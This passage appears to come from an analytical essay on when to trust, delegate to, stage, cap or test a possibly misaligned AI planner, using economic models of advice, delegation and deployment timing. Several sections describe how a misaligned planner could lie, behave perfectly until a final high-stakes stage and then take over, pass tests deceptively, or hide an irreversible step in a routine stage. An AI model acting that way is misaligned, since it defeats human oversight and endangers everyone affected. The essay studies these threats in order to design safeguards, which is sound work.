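The doctor ignores an AI that is no more than 50 percent likely to be aligned because a misaligned adviser can then lie often enough to make the advice uninformative. Suppose a plan is either sound or harmful, the adviser knows which, and there is a 40 percent chance that it is aligned. If a misaligned adviser lies five times out of six, the doctor hears "sound" with probability 0.4 + (0.6 × 1/6) = 0.5 when the plan is sound and 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 when it is harmful, so she learns nothing from the report. When the adviser is more than 50 percent likely to be aligned, lies can't fully cancel the honest reports, even if a misaligned one always lies.

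A misaligned adviser has more trouble hiding the truth when there are more possible answers. Suppose a hacker has broken into one of ten computers, and the adviser knows which. A misaligned adviser has to spread its lies over the nine safe computers. Even if the adviser is only 20 percent likely to be aligned, the computer it names has a 20 percent chance of being the right one, compared with about 9 percent for each of the others, so it makes sense to check that one first. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible answers, the probability of alignment needed for advice to be useful can be as low as 1/N. This threshold is never above one half, provided the person can make use of even slight evidence, and its exact value depends on what the adviser knows.

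The leadership could therefore get some use out of a planner it mostly distrusts by asking it questions that have many possible answers and whose answers people can check, such as where to look for a security flaw. Whether to approve the planner's program is not such a question.

### Yes-or-no decisions

When the person has only two actions and no evidence of her own, the best rule is usually to trust the adviser completely or not at all. Suppose a company is deciding whether to install a security patch that outside engineers wrote. The patch has a 60 percent chance of working, for a gain of 10, and a 40 percent chance of doing damage, for a loss of 5. The adviser knows which will happen.

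Let G be the expected gain from acting when the adviser's evidence favors acting, and L the expected loss from acting when the evidence is against it. Both are weighted by how likely those cases are, so here G = 0.6 × 10 = 6 and L = 0.4 × 5 = 2.

If the company follows an aligned adviser, it installs the patch only when it works, and gains G on average. If it follows a misaligned one, it installs the patch only when it does damage, and loses L. Following the advice is therefore worth

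αG - (1 - α)L

The company could ignore the adviser and never install the patch, which is worth 0. Following the advice beats this if α > L/(L + G), or 25 percent. It could also install the patch without asking, which is worth G - L = 4. Following the advice beats that only if αL > (1 - α)G, which means α > G/(L + G), or 75 percent. The adviser has to pass both tests, so the threshold is

α > max(L, G)/(L + G)

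At 80 percent, following the advice is worth 4.4, which is better than 4. At 70 percent it is worth only 3.6, so the company should install the patch without consulting the adviser.

The company wouldn't gain by following the advice half the time and installing the patch without asking the other half, because the result would be worth the average of the two policies, which can't beat the better one. The threshold is lowest, at 50 percent, when G and L are equal. When they are far apart, the company already has a good idea of what to do, and an adviser needs to be very trustworthy to change its mind.

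The test against never acting has the same form as the break-even probability, except that L replaces the harm from a misaligned planner's program and G replaces the benefit from an aligned planner's program.

### Delegating some decisions but not others

Someone who takes advice still makes the decision, but in delegation the AI makes it. In their work on delegation, Herrmann and colleagues describe an AI by three properties:

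- its accuracy, meaning how reliable its beliefs about the world are
- its value alignment, meaning how closely its objectives match those of the person delegating
- its reach, meaning which decisions and options it has access to

Their result is that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose the AI prefers one option and the person would prefer another even after learning what the AI believes and wants. Some possible decision is a choice between just those two options, and the AI would get it wrong. Even if the person and the AI share values, she has to trust its beliefs totally, which means that whenever she learns it expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must also expect it to be worth at least that much. If she delegates only certain kinds of decision, most of their disagreements may never come up.

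In one of their examples, a box is equally likely to contain -5, 3 or 8. Alice can open it and receive that amount, or leave it shut and get nothing. By herself she should always open it, for an average of 2.00. Bob first learns one of the two amounts that aren't in the box. If he shares Alice's values, he leaves the box shut when he learns that it doesn't contain 8, since -5 and 3 average -1, and opens it otherwise. This strategy gives Alice 2.33 on average.

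Suppose Bob is misaligned and values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. The eager Bob always opens it, which wastes his information and gives Alice 2.00. The reluctant Bob opens it only when he has ruled out -5, which gives her 1.83. The average is 1.92, so Alice is slightly better off deciding for herself.

But she loses so little by delegating to a misaligned Bob that she doesn't need much confidence that he is aligned. If a is the probability that Bob is aligned, delegating is better when 2.33a + 1.92(1 - a) > 2.00, which means a is above about 20 percent.

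This low figure depends on Bob's misalignment being mild. If Bob wanted to hurt Alice, he would open the box only when he had ruled out 8. She would then lose 0.33 on average and would need to be 87.5 percent confident that he was aligned. The formula from *Robust Trust* gives the same answer, with G = 2.33 and L = 0.33. With the same box and information, the required confidence is 20 percent if a misaligned Bob is biased and 87.5 percent if he is hostile. A leadership that knows only how likely its planner is to be misaligned can't tell which of these thresholds applies.

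Access to more options can matter more than accuracy. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each has to decide about a box picked at random from the ones they can access. Alice has three boxes. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0 on average, and one is worth nothing because she would leave it shut, so her overall average is 0.67. Bob can access those three, plus a box worth 2.50 on average and one that always pays 5, which brings his average to 1.90. Alice should let him decide even if he charges her a fee of 1. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she could also gain by delegating to someone who wants to harm her as much as possible, if his worst option is better for her than her best one.

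They add that reach can also make things much worse. Suppose Bob can also open a box containing -1,000. An aligned Bob leaves it shut, so Alice loses nothing. If a misaligned Bob opens it in one decision out of 100, she loses an average of 10 per decision, far more than his other boxes are worth. The leadership wants its planner mainly for its reach, meaning its ability to find programs that people couldn't have found, but those programs include the most harmful ones.

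### Limiting what an AI knows and how much it does

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study an AI that decides which patients to treat. A treated patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps and -1 if it harms, and an untreated patient counts as 0. The hospital knows what share of patients the treatment would help, but not which ones. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its data let it choose patients as well as possible. In the worst case, it is misaligned and uses its data to do as much harm as possible. The hospital gives some weight to each case. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), one interpretation of the weight on the worst case is the probability that the AI is misaligned.

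The risk-reward frontier consists of the arrangements whose best case can't be improved without making the worst case worse. The hospital can restrict the AI either by fixing how many patients it treats, which is easy to check afterward, or by limiting the information it receives.

In a hypothetical group of 18 patients, the treatment would help 8. If the AI has unlimited data and must treat 8 patients, the result is +8 in the best case and -8 in the worst. If it must treat only 4, the result is +4 or -4. The lower limit halves both the possible gain and the possible harm, so the hospital still gives up one unit of gain for every unit of harm it avoids. Whichever limit the hospital picks, the AI is worth using only if it is less than 50 percent likely to be misaligned.

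Limiting the AI's information can improve the trade-off. Suppose the hospital limits the data so that the AI can't pick out any group of patients in which the treatment would help fewer than one in three, and tells it to treat 3 of the 18. At best it helps all 3, for +3, and at worst it helps 1 and harms 2, for -1. The AI is now worth using if it is less than 75 percent likely to be misaligned. If that probability is 62.5 percent, giving the AI unlimited data and having it treat 8 patients loses 2 on average, while limiting the data and treating 3 gains 0.5.

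The best restrictions depend on whether treatment usually helps. If it doesn't, the hospital should allow information that identifies patients who would clearly benefit, but limit information that identifies patients whom treatment would clearly harm. If it does, the hospital should do the opposite.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that a cautious hospital should use the AI only for groups in which the known odds are close to even. They give an example with three age groups. If we interpret the weight on the worst case as the probability of misalignment, their formulas imply these thresholds when the hospital chooses the best restrictions:

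| Age group | Share of patients the treatment helps | Confidence in the AI's alignment needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4 in 9 | 10% |
| 40–75 | 7 in 10 | 29% |
| Over 75 | 1 in 10 | 44% |

If the treatment helps only 1 in 10 patients, the hospital already does fairly well by treating nobody. An aligned AI could improve on this a little, but a misaligned one could harm many patients, and no restriction on its data could guarantee that more than a tenth of those it picked would benefit. When the treatment helps about half of patients, the hospital's own best guess is poor and its restrictions protect patients better. But at the 10 percent threshold the hospital would give the AI almost no discretion, so the low threshold doesn't mean that a barely trustworthy AI could run the ward.

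These ideas are hard to apply to a program to secure the world. The hospital knows from experience how often its treatment works, but nobody knows what share of such programs would help. The break-even chance of success also rises above 50 percent when the possible loss is bigger than the possible gain. With the running case's loss of 0.60 and gain of 0.25, a program is worth carrying out without any advice only if it has at least a 71 percent chance of being good, so "near even" would mean close to 71 percent.

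Restricting a superhuman planner's information may not work either, because the hospital has to know what the AI can infer from the data it receives. For example, the leadership could withhold a list of the networks that run hospital equipment, but a planner much cleverer than its overseers might infer it from electricity bills.

### When the planner writes the option

All of these models limit the possible loss before the adviser gets involved, because somebody else has already created the options. A misaligned adviser can only recommend the wrong one, such as the wrong patch or the wrong patients, whereas a planner writes the option that people then approve.

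The patch example changes if the adviser writes the patch itself. An aligned adviser might produce a patch worth 10, while a misaligned one might produce a patch that does 1,000 worth of damage. The company should install the patch only if it is more than 1,000/1,010, or about 99 percent, confident that the adviser is aligned. It also can't fall back on installing the patch without consulting the adviser, because there is no patch until the adviser writes one.

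A trust region is also hard to define for a program. The doctor can replace a report of 99 percent with one of 64 percent, but the leadership has no obvious way to replace a program with a slightly less extreme one. If it deleted the most alarming steps, the remaining ones might do nothing, or might cause harm that the deleted steps would have prevented.

One way to make the models apply is to have people write the options and ask the planner only to choose among them. Suppose the leadership's staff write a modest program of their own. They think it is equally likely to lower the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points or raise it by 8, and the planner knows which. G and L are then both 4 points, so the planner's advice is worth following if confidence in its alignment is above 50 percent.

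| Confidence in the planner | Staff's program, if the planner recommends it | Planner's own program |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | risk falls by 0.8 points | risk rises by 9 points |
| 80% | risk falls by 2.4 points | risk falls by 8 points |

At 60 percent confidence, the leadership can still benefit a little from the planner's advice on the staff's program. At 80 percent, limiting the planner to this role gives up most of the benefit. If Yudkowsky is right that people couldn't think of any program strong enough to secure the world, the staff's options will always be modest.

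### Stages and caps

The leadership could also let the planner write the program but approve it in stages. Soares compared a real plan to a tree whose later branches don't exist yet, and approving the program in stages lets people reconsider it each time the plan branches.

Suppose the early stages are reversible, and let d be the probability that a misaligned planner gives itself away before the first irreversible one. If it does, the leadership stops and faces the ordinary risk of refusing, r. If it doesn't, the leadership goes ahead and faces m. The risk from a misaligned planner is therefore dr + (1 - d)m instead of m, and the break-even probability becomes

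p* = (1 - d)(m - r)/((1 - d)(m - r) + r - e)

With the numbers from the running case at r = 0.30, this gives:

| Chance that a misaligned planner gives itself away in time (d) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% |

This is a big improvement if d is high, but it assumes that the leadership can undo the early stages and that those stages use up no lead time. Herrmann and colleagues also consider learning by trial and error, in which a person repeatedly chooses whether to delegate and sees how it turns out. Their simulated learners generally settled on the better choice, but Herrmann and colleagues warn that this approach becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Fudenberg and Liang leave extending their model to repeated decisions for future work, noting that early delegation would provide information about the AI's alignment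 at the risk of early harm.

Reviewers could also approve a stage only if they can see for themselves why it is useful. *MONA* (2025) describes a similar rule for training AI agents, in which each step earns a reward for its immediate result, plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. A long strategy earns no extra reward if the overseer can't see the point of it, so the agent has no reason to learn it. In the running case, however, reviewers can't say why the later steps should work, so this rule would stop the program early.

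The leadership could also cap the program's scope, for example by letting the planner monitor only a tenth of the world's computing clusters. If this cut both the benefit and the possible harm to a tenth, the gain would be 0.025 and the loss 0.06, but the break-even probability would still be 71 percent. Fudenberg and Liang's treatment limits have the same weakness, since they reduce the stakes without improving the odds.

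A cap lowers the required confidence only if it reduces harm more than benefit. It could do so because a planner with little power may be unable to cause a catastrophe. If a cap reduced the loss to 0.06 but the gain only to 0.05, the break-even probability would fall to about 55 percent. But a cap could also reduce benefit more than harm, since monitoring a tenth of the clusters does little good if the rival can use the rest.

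Dworczak and Smolin recommend setting limits like these in advance instead of deciding case by case how far to trust an AI. People would act directly on recommendations within an approved range. They would scale back anything more aggressive or send it for extra tests and human sign-off. Something other than the planner has to enforce the limits, and people have to keep the final say.

### Harmless until the last stage

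A misaligned planner could defeat staged approval by behaving perfectly until the stage that gives it what it wants. Economists have studied this problem in human advisers for decades. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models people whose motives are uncertain and who become credible by being consistently accurate and useful. He describes when it is in such a person's interest to "cash in on his reputation". Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study secret intelligence sources, note that in earlier research on reputation, a period of building trust typically comes before the exploitation.

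Whether a misaligned planner would wait to seize something depends on how much the stakes grow from one stage to the next. Suppose it could seize something worth 1 to it in an early stage, after which people would shut it down, or something worth 100 in the last stage. It should wait if it has more than a 1 percent chance of reaching the last stage. If every stage were worth the same, it would gain nothing by waiting, and people would lose at most one stage's worth before they caught it.

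It is natural to raise the stakes gradually with someone you don't know. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) find that in a model of repeated advice, the stakes rise over time when the potential conflict of interest is large. Starting small limits early losses and may expose an impatient adviser, but it also rewards a patient one, and a misaligned adviser need not be impatient.

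The stages of a program to secure the world would probably differ greatly in how much power they give the planner. The early ones might repair security flaws and install monitoring software, while the last might let the planner shut down any computing cluster on Earth. An aligned planner needs that power to stop the rivals, and a misaligned one could use it to take over, so either would do the early work well to get it. Most of the benefit may also come from the last stage, in which case stopping just before it would leave the world with little protection.

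Harm can also build up without any single stage being dangerous. Ten stages might each hand over a tenth of a country's power grid. People could reverse any one of them while they still controlled the rest, but after the tenth they would have nothing left to reverse it with. Reviewers should ask at each stage whether they could still undo all the stages so far. They should also decide where the stages begin and end, because a planner that did so could put the irreversible step inside a stage that looked routine.

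Starting with the work most likely to reveal misalignment would help. For example, the leadership could first ask the planner for tools that help reviewers understand the later steps. A misaligned planner would then have to help people find the harm in its own program, or do the job badly and risk being caught. It might still build tools that worked on every step except the harmful one.

Suppose the leadership starts 60 percent confident in its planner, nine stages go well, and the tenth carries nearly all the benefit and danger. If half of all misaligned planners would have revealed their misalignment by then, the leadership's confidence should rise to 75 percent, which is enough to approve the tenth stage at r = 0.30. If none of them would have, its confidence should stay at 60 percent, and it should refuse the tenth stage however well the first nine went.

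## Waiting and testing before approval

In most of the calculations so far, the leadership in the running case either approved the planner's program or refused it for good. But the leadership can also refuse today, use some of its lead time to test the planner, and decide again with better evidence. So the choice is often between approving today and perhaps approving in a few months.

### What a test is worth

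Suppose the leadership has a three-month test. Aligned planners always pass it, and half of misaligned planners fail. The leadership would approve the program after a pass and permanently refuse it after a failure. Let w be the chance that a rival causes a catastrophe during the test. As before, the program carries a 90 percent risk if the planner is misaligned and a 5 percent risk if it is aligned. Permanent refusal carries a 30 percent risk, which includes w.

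At 80 percent confidence, approving today gives a 78 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the leadership tests first, things can go well in three ways:

- The planner is aligned and its program succeeds (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76).
- The planner is misaligned and passes anyway, but its program does no great harm (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01).
- The planner is misaligned and fails, the leadership refuses, and no rival causes a catastrophe (0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07).

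The first two also require the world to get through the three months, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.77(1 - w) + 0.07. If w is zero, the chance is 84 percent, so testing cuts the risk from 22 to 16 percent. Testing is better than approving today if w is below about 8 percent.

The same calculation at other levels of confidence gives two thresholds, much like those for a doctor who can order a diagnostic test:

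| Chance of catastrophe during the test (w) | Refuse for good below | Approve at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | never |
| 2% | 57% | 94% |
| 5% | 60% | 86% |
| 10% | 66% | 76% |
| 13% or more | 71% | 71% |

With no test available, the leadership could approve the plan at 71 percent confidence. If there is a test that exposes the world to a 2 percent danger, the leadership needs 94 percent confidence to approve without it. Between these two thresholds, it should test first. The test also helps at 60 percent confidence, where the leadership would otherwise refuse for good, because a pass would raise its confidence to 75 percent, which is enough to approve.

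### Why irreversibility favors waiting

If the leadership wrongly refuses today, it can still approve next month. If it wrongly approves, it may never get to make another decision.

Economists have studied this asymmetry in business investment. As *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) explains, a firm should generally want more than a positive expected profit before making an investment it can't reverse, because it could wait and learn more. This holds only if better evidence is coming. If nothing the leadership could learn would change its mind, it may as well act on its best estimate now, even if the result is permanent. And if it could undo the program at any time without loss, it could approve the program and see what happened.

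A race complicates the argument because refusal can become permanent too. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning that not every chance to decide later is a genuine option. Anyone who waits needs a credible right to act later and a limit on how much they can lose by waiting. The leadership can't be sure of either, because if the rival deploys a dangerous system first, the planner's program may no longer work and there may be nobody left to carry it out.

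Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. Waiting may reveal a technology's dangers even if nobody expands its use. Expanding its use reveals more, but in their model expansion is irreversible, so holding back preserves the option of stopping later. They consider a regulator overseeing a better-informed firm that may not care enough about harm to others. The best worst-case protection is a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

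A cap like this on the planner's program would resemble approval in stages, and a patient misaligned planner could defeat it in the same way. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the technology is either good or bad and does not hide which it is.

### How far the risk should fall before deployment

Waiting can also make a system safer by giving researchers time to improve it. In 2021 Damon Binder built a simple model of how long to wait for such improvements, and Bostrom cites it among earlier work on the question. In the model, humanity faces catastrophe from other causes at a constant rate of g per year until someone deploys a superintelligent system. R is the risk that the system, if deployed now, would be misaligned and kill everyone. Safety research lowers R at a proportional rate of s per year. An aligned system would make humanity permanently safe.

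If a developer deploys after t years, the chance of a good outcome is

e^(-gt) × (1 - R)

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait. Waiting a little longer lowers R at a rate of sR per year. But it also brings a catastrophe at a rate of g, which would destroy the 1 - R chance that deployment would have gone well. The developer should therefore keep waiting as long as

sR > g(1 - R)

Moving the terms with R to one side gives R(g + s) > g, so the developer should deploy once R has fallen to

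g/(g + s)

The table applies this to a system that starts with a 50 percent risk. The last row uses invented rates to illustrate a race.

| Background danger per year (g) | Safety progress per year (s) | Deploy when the risk falls to | Time to wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% | 13 months | 57% |

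Deploying immediately would give a 50 percent chance of a good outcome in every row. Waiting about a year is worthwhile even in the race, though it helps much less than a long wait in a calm world.

The model treats both rates as constant and known, ignores outcomes worse than extinction, and assumes that research can push the risk toward zero. But in the running case, an aligned planner's program still carries a 5 percent risk, so better alignment alone could not bring the risk down to 1 percent.

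The assumption of a constant background danger has a strange consequence. If safety research makes no progress, s is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, so the developer should deploy immediately even if the system will almost certainly kill everyone. Under that assumption, the danger would eventually destroy humanity anyway, so any chance of escape is better than none. But people might reduce the danger in other ways. If a lasting agreement between governments ended it, there would be no reason to take that gamble.

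The formula also shows why decision-makers who care mainly about their own survival may deploy too early. For example, a government that fears destruction in a war may face a 1 percent annual risk of its own end, while humanity faces a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction. With safety progress at 10 percent, the government would deploy when the deployment risk fell to 9 percent, although it would be better for humanity to wait until that risk fell to 1 percent. A new safety technique that cut the deployment risk from 15 to 5 percent would then put the government in the "dangerous valley", where it deploys too early.

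### Bostrom's timing models

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching now with never launching, and under it a risk of up to about 97 percent is acceptable. But he points out that a heart patient can also postpone the operation. A safer method may become available, though the disease could kill the patient first.

In his fuller model, the cost of waiting is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. People with an average of 40 years left die at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year, and he assumes a successful launch would cut that to about 0.07 percent. If d0 and d1 are the death rates before and after a launch, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

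(d0 - d1)/(d0 + s)

This is almost Binder's formula, with the ordinary death rate in place of the rate of catastrophe. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 percent. Binder's formula gives about 1 percent for similar progress when the rate of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year. Nearly all of the difference comes from counting each person's death instead of the end of humanity.

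Bostrom calculates how long to wait before launching, depending on the initial risk:

| Risk removed by safety work each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
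| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to launch and very slow progress isn't worth waiting for. Other assumptions change the length of the wait but not this pattern. At a 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent progress, valuing future years less by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait from about 9 to 11 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to about 7 years. If medicine slowed aging dramatically without superintelligence, the wait would lengthen, since people would have more time to wait for a safer system.

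Safety research probably advances unevenly. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. If so, the best pause once the system exists is often a few months or a few years. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before using it fully.

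He also models tests. At first, the decision-maker doesn't know whether the system's risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the decision-maker gets a test result. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date.

This is encouraging for the leadership, but Bostrom's tests reveal risk more reliably than the ones it has. In his model, a system with a 99 percent risk fails a test 99 percent of the time. A deceptive planner could carry a risk nearly that high and still pass almost every test. Repeated passes would then lead the leadership to approve early when the planner is dangerous.

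Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't support a particular policy by itself, and he asks readers not to fixate on the numbers. In the online discussion of the paper, he said he wouldn't argue that counting only people alive now is the correct moral view.

### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls that caveat "a kind of deniability clause". If people object that the conclusions are reckless, he says, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for publishing this analysis first and putting off the one that takes future generations into account.

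Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people alive today want. He cares about future generations himself, and he expects most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in return for even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

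Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the online discussion, saying that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. He also expected people to quote the paper loosely to argue for speeding up, despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait, but that people also have elderly parents, and concern for them is a reason to hurry. He agreed that wanting the world not to end matters, but said it belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had set aside. He thinks it is useful to study one part of a complicated moral view at a time, and conceded that people might well misuse the paper.

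A critic whom other readers call Oliver argued that the view fails when applied to the past, because it would have given earlier generations reason to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments in practice care much more about their current citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. Oliver agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. He thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

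Oliver's argument seems stronger to me, because even modest concern for the future changes Bostrom's results a lot. If the risk in Bostrom's model starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date for people now alive is after about 9 years, when the risk is 19 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, until the risk was about 6 percent.

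The dispute hardly matters for the leadership's three-month test, though. Bostrom says about 170,000 people die every day. If the planner's program would immediately end almost all of those deaths, about 15 million people would die because of a three-month delay. At 80 percent confidence and with a 2 percent danger during the wait, testing lowers the risk of catastrophe from 22 to about 17.5 percent. If a catastrophe means extinction, testing saves about 360 million of the 8 billion people now alive, on average, so even someone who gives no weight to future generations should want the test.

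### When waiting has no value

All of this assumes a test that can tell aligned and misaligned planners apart. Without one, at 80 percent confidence, a three-month wait that carries a 2 percent danger raises the total risk from 22 to about 24 percent and brings no benefit. Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers will let the results change what they do, so even a good test is useless if the leadership would ignore a failure. The leadership should therefore agree before the test how it will respond to each result, while nobody has a disappointing result to explain away.

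What a developer does during a pause matters as much as how long the pause lasts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, though with diminishing returns. But a developer could stop improving its models and spend the time selling access to the ones it has.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares these kinds of pause. He models the 18 months in which AI might go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything. In his model, the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent. Most of the numbers are either judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or illustrative assumptions. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

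In Gan's model, the value of a short pause, per month, is

(safety knowledge gained per month × danger still ahead) - danger of running the current system for a month

A short pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points per month if safety research keeps its usual share of computing power. If the developer also moves the computing power it was using to improve its models into safety research, the reduction is about 6 points per month. If safety research produces nothing, the pause makes things worse.

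The same happens if the pause comes too late. By then the current system is already dangerous to run, and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. An ordinary pause no longer helps if it starts after about month 16 of the 18, or after about month 15 if the developer devotes all its computing power to customers during the pause.

Gan's results conflict somewhat with Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause. In Gan's basic scenario, a year-long pause does the most good at the beginning, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. The beginning is still best even if stronger systems make safety research three times as productive. Waiting until about month 9 is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as systems improve, and even then the later pause leaves a 27 percent risk instead of 30. The disagreement is partly about how much researchers can learn from weaker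 systems, and partly about how dangerous it is to keep a very capable system running, which Bostrom's main models mostly leave out. The leadership already has its planner, so it can no longer choose an early pause, but it can make a late one less dangerous by restricting what the planner can access during testing.

Rivals also limit how long a pause can help. Gan treats the lead over them as a fixed deadline, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading one halted. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. He also warns that chips and better algorithms can accumulate during a broader pause, making progress more sudden and more dangerous when the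 pause ends.

If the leader learns nothing during a pause while its rivals keep working, the pause is worse than no pause, because the leader faces the same decision later with less time to carry it out. If the rival is six months behind and the program needs four months to stop it, the leadership has two months for testing. The danger from that rival may be very low during those two months, which makes them a good time to test. A three-month test would finish a month too late, and a constant yearly rate like the one in Binder's model would not show this deadline.

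If the leadership can't shorten the test, it could run only the part most likely to expose a misaligned planner. Suppose this part takes two months and catches 30 percent of misaligned planners, compared with 50 percent for the full test. With 80 percent confidence in the planner's alignment and a 1 percent danger during the wait, the partial test would still lower the risk from 22 to about 19 percent.
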